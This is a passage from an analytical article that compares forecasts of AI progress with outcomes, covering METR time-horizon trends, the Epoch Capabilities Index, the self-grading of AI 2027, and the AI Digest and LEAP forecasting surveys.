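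The extrapolation itself is simple. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months:

Horizon = starting horizon × 2^(*m*/*d*)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. The table extends this at both rates.

| Doubling time | November 2025 | February 2027 | One working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 hours | 11 hours | Mid-2029 |
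| 4 months | 4.8 hours | 64 hours | August 2027 |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The forecast that assumed a doubling every four months was almost exactly right, while the one that assumed a doubling every seven months gave half the measured value. Choosing the rate was the hard part, and the choice matters more over longer periods. The two forecasts differ by a factor of two after nine months and six after two years.

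The close match was partly luck. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to more than 21 hours, so even the slow forecast was inside it. In January 2026, METR repeated its measurements with 228 tasks, including more than twice as many as before that take people eight hours or longer. The new estimate for Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The slow forecast was now outside the interval, although the starting figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also uncertain.

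The larger set of tasks also changed the estimated rate of progress:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revision lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks can therefore shift the trend by about a fifth. The fastest rate, 89 days per doubling, would also have overestimated progress in 2025. At that rate, one hour in February becomes about eight and a half hours by November, well above METR's estimate for Opus 4.5.

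Some of the speed-up in 2024 may come from using human time to measure how hard tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and o1's about 40, so the leading models had moved through most of this easy range by the end of 2024. The scale therefore probably exaggerated their progress that year, but this can't explain the rise from one hour to five during 2025.

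Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the revised figures, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets, a limit Ord had also pointed out. But in February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than twice its estimate for Opus 4.5, which was less than three months older. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had to revise her month-old predictions because she had underestimated progress, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*.

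### Reliability, realism and the ceiling at 16 hours

The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% one for someone who can't easily check an AI's work, and it is much shorter. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that one can't learn anything about reliable performance from a graph that requires only 50% success. That is a good reason not to read "14 hours" as the length of job one can hand over, but it doesn't cast doubt on the trend, because Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 80% as at 50%.

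The human times also have weaknesses. The people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelance contractor would be. Kwa and colleagues found that, on some of METR's own programming work, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take an experienced maintainer seven to 24 minutes. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

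*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis from November, suggests that the human sample affects models' horizons far more than their growth. METR ignores failed human attempts when it rates a task's length, although people failed almost half of their attempts at the longer tasks. Taking these failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, it may have underrated those tasks' length, which would also affect the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

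Witkin's objection to the tasks themselves is harder to answer. A program can score all of them, they involve no colleagues or competitors, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. They already vary widely within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, but shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. In the OpenAI data that Naam cites, the 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

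METR also had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that by April 2026, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. Lee concluded that the recent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

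In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The result showed that Mythos could do most of METR's test tasks, but not whether its horizon was 16 hours or 60. At a four-month doubling time, 16 hours would put Mythos on the trend, and 60 hours would put it more than seven months ahead. As of September, the chart had no figures for the later models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

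On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set of tests that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These tasks are closer to research than bug fixing is, so the results are a reason not to treat long software horizons as evidence for the expert reading of AGI.

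METR has also tried measuring horizons in money instead of hours. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which a person becomes cheaper than an AI for the same improvement. The Decoder reports that on the NanoGPT speedrun, the six models METR tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, or at most about 22 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. This measure does not require a collection of week-long tasks, because people can keep improving the same program for as long as they like. However, it does require a reliable estimate of what human improvements cost, and METR's estimate is very rough.

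### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a second trend that doesn't depend on how long tasks take people. Epoch AI uses many models' scores on many benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. This lets it compare two models that took different tests, much as chess ratings can rank two players who have never played each other. The index also keeps working after a benchmark is saturated, as long as harder ones have replaced it. Its weakness is that a point on the index has no plain meaning, unlike an hour of work.

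The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared, and by July 2026 the leading score was growing by about 15 points a year. On Anthropic's version of the index, 15 points is roughly the difference between GPT-4o and o1. The faster rise supports METR's finding that progress sped up, but only partially, because many of the ECI's benchmarks, like METR's, consist of tasks with checkable answers.

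In May 2026, Marcus used the ECI to argue against alarm over Mythos, which was close to the index's trend. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, drawing on the company's own version of the index. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's researchers found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

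As thezvi explains, the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes a steeper trend more likely. The two patterns lead to different forecasts. If an index rises by 15 points a year, a one-off jump of 10 points leaves it 10 points above the old trend two years later, while a doubled rate leaves it 30 points above.

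Outsiders can't check much of the case for a steeper trend. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published report because it could have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The report also drew on informal polls in which employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such estimates deserve little weight on their own. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them.

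### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a narrative forecast by the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In it, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a contributor to the scenario, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The scenario also included figures for intermediate dates, so people could start checking it long before 2027.

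The AI Futures Project did this itself in February 2026. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project calculated a pace multiplier for each prediction:

Pace = actual progress / predicted progress over the same period

A pace of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. On a simple reading of the formula, that is a gain of 2.5 points out of a predicted 13, or a pace of about 0.2. Forecasters in AI Digest's survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

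| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how one weights the predictions. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. The project instead averaged within categories first, so that computing power counted once, and got between 58% and 66%. Suppose, for example, that the seven computing predictions have a pace of 100% and the other eight, in four categories, have a pace of 50%. The average over predictions is 73%, but the average over the five categories is 60%. The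 project's choice is reasonable, because the main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. But someone could cite the 84% median to argue that *AI 2027* was nearly on schedule.

In early 2026, the 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from AI 2027's April 2025 model. However, the project had published a graph with the wrong curve, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace shown there. The fair grade for the published forecast is 0.66, since readers saw that curve, but 1.04 is better for judging whether the method works.

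Progress in early 2026 was also a weak test of that method, even though it was on schedule, because the method's forecast curve gets steeper over time. The method implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To reach that from Opus 4.6's roughly one hour, the horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks, much faster than any rate METR had measured over a year or more.

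The lowest grade was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, which progressed at only 17% of the forecast pace. A member of the project, commenting on the newsletter Second Thoughts, said this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting uplift. For example, if they had forecast a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 but later decided that uplift had really gone from 1.05 to 1.25, the true increase would be two-thirds of the predicted one. Measured from the original starting point of 1.2, however, progress would be only 0.05 out of 0.3, or 17%. The AI Futures Project said that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. The grade still reflects a mistake, since the authors overestimated in early 2025 how much AI was already helping researchers.

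Most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 held up better than its numerical predictions. It said that agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work, and both happened. But descriptions are easier to satisfy than numbers, and the authors were grading their own predictions. They acknowledged that some of the descriptions were already true when they published them.

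In July 2026, the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, with a central figure of about 75%. The estimate rose at least partly because the project had dropped the old predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, so the miss on SWE-bench Verified no longer counted. The scenario was also wrong about China, which had not merged its AI companies' work into one national effort by mid-2026.

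### How the authors' own dates moved

*AI 2027* has its rapid takeoff begin around January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027. This assumes that the pace stays constant, but the authors expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff until mid-2028.

Their own forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mainly because its authors expected less help from AI in the meantime. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. By the spring he had moved it earlier, to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both dates are for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company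 would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

In July the project stopped relying mainly on time horizons and gave most weight to coding uplift, because nobody could say how long a horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around spring 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, it would arrive in autumn 2027. The rate is about as uncertain as it was for time horizons in 2025, and uplift is harder to measure.

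METR's report on Anthropic then changed the AI 2027 authors' minds again. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher", which could take over AI research, will probably arrive in 2027. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously put his median around 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4% chance that progress would speed up as much as it did.

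The authors now say that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, they gave this acceleration their lowest grade. Some of the change is real, but the large swing also shows how little anyone outside the AI companies knows about the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less likely than not. The authors' dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies or governments do, and no such AI arrives in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

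## Two forecasting surveys: AI Digest's for 2025 and the LEAP panel

A handful of people wrote *AI 2027* and graded it themselves, whereas two larger projects collected numerical forecasts from hundreds of people under written rules. AI Digest surveyed people for forecasts about the end of 2025, and the median benchmark forecasts were mostly close. The Forecasting Research Institute started the LEAP panel half a year later with more prominent experts, whose forecasts of what AI could do in 2026 have mostly been too low.

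### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when people were debating whether AI progress had stalled. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Respondents heard about the survey mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (AI Digest, 2025) adds that some well-known researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in their followers.

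The respondents were not a representative sample of the field. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. One might have expected such a group to overestimate a single year's progress.

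| Measure | What it covers | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 equals a strong human solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real Python programs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
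| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Company revenue | Yearly rate at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the five median benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On RE-Bench, human experts' median score in eight hours was 0.66 and their 90th percentile was 1.22, so respondents correctly expected AI to rise from just below the median to nearly the 90th percentile. The outcome of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven problems, and other models might have done better.

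The largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, partly because AI Digest gave respondents a wrong starting value. It told them that the best score was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. Some respondents also expected companies to withhold high scores, since a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, people argued that companies trained their models specifically for this test and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Both arguments were reasonable, but scores stopped near 81%, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why. In its own runs, the models together had solved 87% of the problems, but no single model could solve all of those.

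The survey measured revenue as an annualised figure, which is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The starting value was out of date here too, because OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the corrected starting value. The old figure therefore explains about 40% of the forecast's error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

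### Intervals, timelines and o3

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. Epoch AI calculated how many of these contained the result:

| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 87% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 77% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70% |
| Company revenue | 111 | 58% |

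Over all 906 intervals, the share is about 77%, close to the 80% expected with good calibration. However, this is weaker evidence than 906 separate forecasts, because everyone forecast the same seven results. If one more company had doubled its revenue in December, dozens of intervals would have missed at once. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the 86% may refer to the earlier figure.

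People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but they were no more accurate. They averaged −0.014 on the survey's scoring scale, where higher is better, and the others averaged +0.059, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39). The 2025 results therefore don't show which group is right about the date, although AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading would put AI on track for 2030, since the median benchmark forecasts were about right and the median date for human-level machines was 2030. Two people can agree that a score will reach 80% and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the benchmark measures little of what matters.

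OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so we can see how one result changed people's minds. FrontierMath has several hundred original problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. About a quarter are at the level of strong undergraduates, half need graduate training and a quarter need a specialist. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI then reported about 24% for o3.

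The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was around 30 points below the eventual 40.7%, and o3 had already beaten that forecast by the end of 2024. The median from people who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was close to the result because it combined these low and high forecasts, and a different proportion of early and late answers would have made it less accurate.

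The later group's overestimate was understandable. OpenAI had measured o3's score itself, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best figure for o3 was about 19%. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch AI held back.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR came third in the survey with forecasts she registered on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she nonetheless reports that she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and forecast revenue of about $17 billion, a little over half the true figure. She points out that people usually complain of the opposite, that forecasters underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness.

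For the end of 2026, Cotra's median forecasts were 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon and $110 billion for the combined revenue of the same three companies. Her 20th and 80th percentiles for revenue were $60 billion and $300 billion. By early March she thought the time-horizon forecast was clearly too low. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion in July, so revenue will probably also exceed her median but stay well inside her range. She also gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 one AI system would outdo the leading human expert in every field, which is roughly what Musk had predicted for 2025.

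Cotra's ten predictions about tasks are a small test of calibration. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%, so she expected AI to complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. In August, Planned Obsolescence counted two of the easier tasks as done. One was beating a Pokémon game without special help, which Claude Opus 4.7 first did in May and Claude Fable 5 did much faster in June. A third easier task, writing a simple visual novel, was probably done, and a fourth, making a coherent four-minute video, was close. Only one of the harder tasks, in mathematics, was arguably done.

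AI was therefore near Cotra's expected total with four and a half months to go. She estimated that it was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. This is a rough judgement about ten tasks, which she chose partly because they were easy to specify. Easily specified tasks tend to suit AI.

### How the LEAP panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each month, panellists answer questions with written resolution criteria. They forecast quantities by giving a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The institute pays prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three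 surveys.

Ordinary expert surveys are sensitive to question wording, the choice of respondents, and anchoring (the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees), according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The review also notes that surveying the same people again can help separate real changes of opinion from noise.

LEAP did this with a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among experts who answered both times, the level they expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026. Superforecasters' expectations rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. If the second survey had used new people, changes this small could have come from who happened to reply. Repeating questions doesn't prevent anchoring, though, as the panel's forecast about AI at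 work shows.

### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes so far

| Quantity and date | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | As above |
| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
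| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts' clearest miss was on FrontierMath. The median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030 was 93%, which means a one-in-four chance of a higher score. AI passed that level more than four years early. The forecast for the end of 2025 was much better, with the result just inside the median expert's range of 23% to 41%.

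Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, writes that he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. But the first survey, which contained this question, asked about 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so his 32% was probably for the start of 2026. If so, he was about nine points too low, a much smaller error than he reports. A straight line between the experts' medians for the start of 2026 and the start of 2028 gives an estimate of about 43% for the end of 2026.

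The panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included the time-horizon question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that panellists saw a starting value of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. The result beat the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', so nearly all of the progress that experts had expected over eight months had already happened. Todd says that AI had already reached in April the three hours that most people expected for the end of the year, which is strictly true only for the public's median.

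The same survey included a question about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. This definition is much stricter than the expert reading. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if that happened, a median date of 2050. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance that a median date implies gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

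One of LEAP's scenarios for 2030 was "rapid" progress, in which AI competes with the best human minds. The institute asked experts what share of panellists would choose this scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. It first reported their answer, 23%, as the chance they saw of rapid progress by 2030. But someone certain that 23% of panellists would choose the scenario and someone who thought this only slightly more likely than not would both have answered 23%. The institute changed its wording after readers objected.

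### Were only company leaders too optimistic?

In his October 2026 comparison, Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over 18 months. He writes that mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

The first half of this is broadly right about measurable abilities in 2026, but too sweeping for 2025. AI Digest's respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified, and Cotra overestimated most of the benchmarks. *AI 2027*, which was not written by AI company leaders, also predicted somewhat faster progress than happened, as Todd notes. He ranks superforecasters as the group that underestimated AI most. That was true of the institute's 2022 tournament, but on LEAP's time-horizon question superforecasters were slightly ahead of the experts.

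Comparing forecasts with results before the deadline also tends to reveal underestimates first. If revenue passes $90 billion in July, a forecast of $90 billion for December is already too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is an example, and he acknowledges that it may be too optimistic. The large misses on FrontierMath are real whenever the comparison is made, but the number of forecasts found to be too low or too high will change once the year is over.

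His claim about company leaders is harder to test. Allowing up to three times as long as Musk forecast in December 2024 moves his deadline from the end of 2025 to about the end of 2027, and doing the same for his 2020 forecast moves that deadline to 2035. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Altman said that month that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Neither deadline has passed, so it is too early to call the leaders' errors small on the forecasts that matter most for AGI. Musk's original deadline has already passed without AI meeting the standard he set.

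### Why one set of medians was closer

Both groups forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. AI Digest's respondents forecast 40%, LEAP's experts forecast 31%, and the result was 40.7%. The experts answered months later, which should have given them an advantage. Their forecast may have been lower partly because the institute showed them Epoch AI's 19% for o4-mini, while most of AI Digest's respondents had just seen OpenAI's 24% for o3. AI Digest had also attracted people who expected fast progress, and in 2025 that expectation made their forecasts more accurate.

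However, most of the gap between the two projects comes from the periods they covered. AI Digest asked about one year, when the faster trend since 2024 continued. LEAP's worst misses concern 2026, when progress sped up again. Cotra did well in AI Digest's survey but, by her own account, was then too cautious about 2026. AI Digest's respondents might also have been too low if they had forecast two years ahead. In January, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed a new survey of forecasts for the end of 2026, which will allow a fairer comparison once its questions resolve.

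LEAP's time-horizon forecasts are direct evidence of which trend people used. Going from 1.5 hours to the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings. Over the eight and a half months from the start of the survey to the end of 2026, that is about one doubling every seven months, the slow rate that METR had estimated from data since 2019. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.5 hours. Todd forecast six hours and says this seems on track.

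Experts were even more cautious about the longer term. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. At the slow rate, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by the autumn of 2027, so the typical expert must have expected progress to slow down. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is closer to the slow trend, and the public's date of 2037 is much later.

Early on, Todd forecast halfway between the two trends. That was sensible while he was unsure, but it meant his forecasts would be too low if the fast trend continued. He also says he misjudged how progress appears on a percentage scale.

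### Halfway in percentages and in log-odds

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time. A common way to straighten it is to convert each score *p* into log-odds:

Log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, lower scores are negative and higher scores are positive. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 12.5% in a year. Its odds of solving a problem have gone from 1 to 49 up to 1 to 7, a sevenfold increase. If the odds keep growing sevenfold a year, the score develops as follows:

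| Year | Odds | Log-odds | Score | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | −3.89 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 to 7 | −1.95 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 23% |
| 3 | 7 to 1 | 1.95 | 87.5% | 33.5% |
| 4 | 49 to 1 | 3.89 | 98% | 44% |

By year 1 the score has risen less than a quarter of the way from 2% to 50% in percentage points, but exactly halfway in log-odds. Someone who extends the percentages in a straight line would predict 23% for year 2, when the score is actually 50%.

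Averaging percentages can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a forecaster in year 2 thinks the score might stay at 50% or might reach 98% by year 4. The average of the two percentages is 74%, but the midpoint in log-odds is 87.5%, so averaging percentages is too cautious in the upper half of the scale. In the lower half it gives too high a forecast. The average of 2% and 50% is 26%, but the midpoint in log-odds is 12.5%.

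This scale explains some of the errors on FrontierMath, especially those from people who started at 2%, but not the largest one. The best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% in December. Extending that trend to the end of September 2026 gives about 64% in a straight line and 68% in log-odds, but the actual score was 94%. A forecaster who had used log-odds correctly would still have been 26 points too low, because progress sped up.

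LEAP's experts expected progress to slow. Their median forecasts imply that log-odds would rise by about 0.5 a year in 2026 and 2027 and by 0.3 a year after that, compared with 0.9 a year for the rest of 2025. Some wrote that the fastest progress was over and that scores were approaching the flat part of the curve, which was an odd expectation when the benchmark score was only 19%. One mathematician doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics, saying that it demands a kind of creativity that does not come from patterns in language.

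### What accurate benchmark forecasts say about effects on the world

AI Digest's survey also covered risks and public opinion, and its forecasts on these were less accurate. The median respondent expected the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%. It rose to about 0.6%, or six people in a poll of 1,000. Respondents who gave much higher figures had often expected the public to be alarmed by job losses or worried about AI safety.

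The risk questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. Respondents gave a median of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. AI Digest resolved all three as yes. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. The weapons rating covered inventing a new kind of threat, which many respondents doubted a model could do, but also giving real help to people with only basic training, a level Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 reached. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, which made the questions harder to resolve, and AI Digest at first expected the weapons question to have no clear answer.

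The LEAP panel may have underestimated AI use at work because the starting value it was shown was too low. Todd reports that most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the figure was 5.7%. Panellists had seen a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study, so they were forecasting a doubling. The study's later version implied about 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% is on the same scale as that revised figure, use grew only 1.4-fold, which is less growth than panellists expected.

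Revenue is the strongest evidence that AI has become useful faster than forecasters expected. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel says models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much of anyone's job AI does. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and he finds there have been none.

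Mathematicians' use of AI grew soon after its test scores improved. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI help rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Greater openness about using AI may explain some of the rise, but probably not all of a sixfold increase in four months.

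The AI research problems in RE-Bench are tidy, give quick feedback and can be tackled one at a time, while engineers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. In a forecasting study by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters said that a score above human level on RE-Bench would hardly change their estimate of the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, partly because many already expected AI to saturate the benchmark by 2027. They would put that chance at about one in five if AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects.

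## How to assess the next claim, with one for 2026 worked through

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Musk told Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of the year and would arrive "no later than next year" (World Economic Forum, 2026). Anyone can assess a forecast like this in eight steps.

1. Fix the exact wording and decide which reading of AGI it implies. A loose definition can make almost any claim true. In the same month, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, declared "AGI is here, now". It had defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out", according to Liu, in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*.
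2. Write resolution criteria before weighing the evidence. Otherwise it is tempting to choose a rule that gives the answer one prefers. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, advise looking for the most reasonable checkable version of a vague prediction, without making it weaker or stronger.
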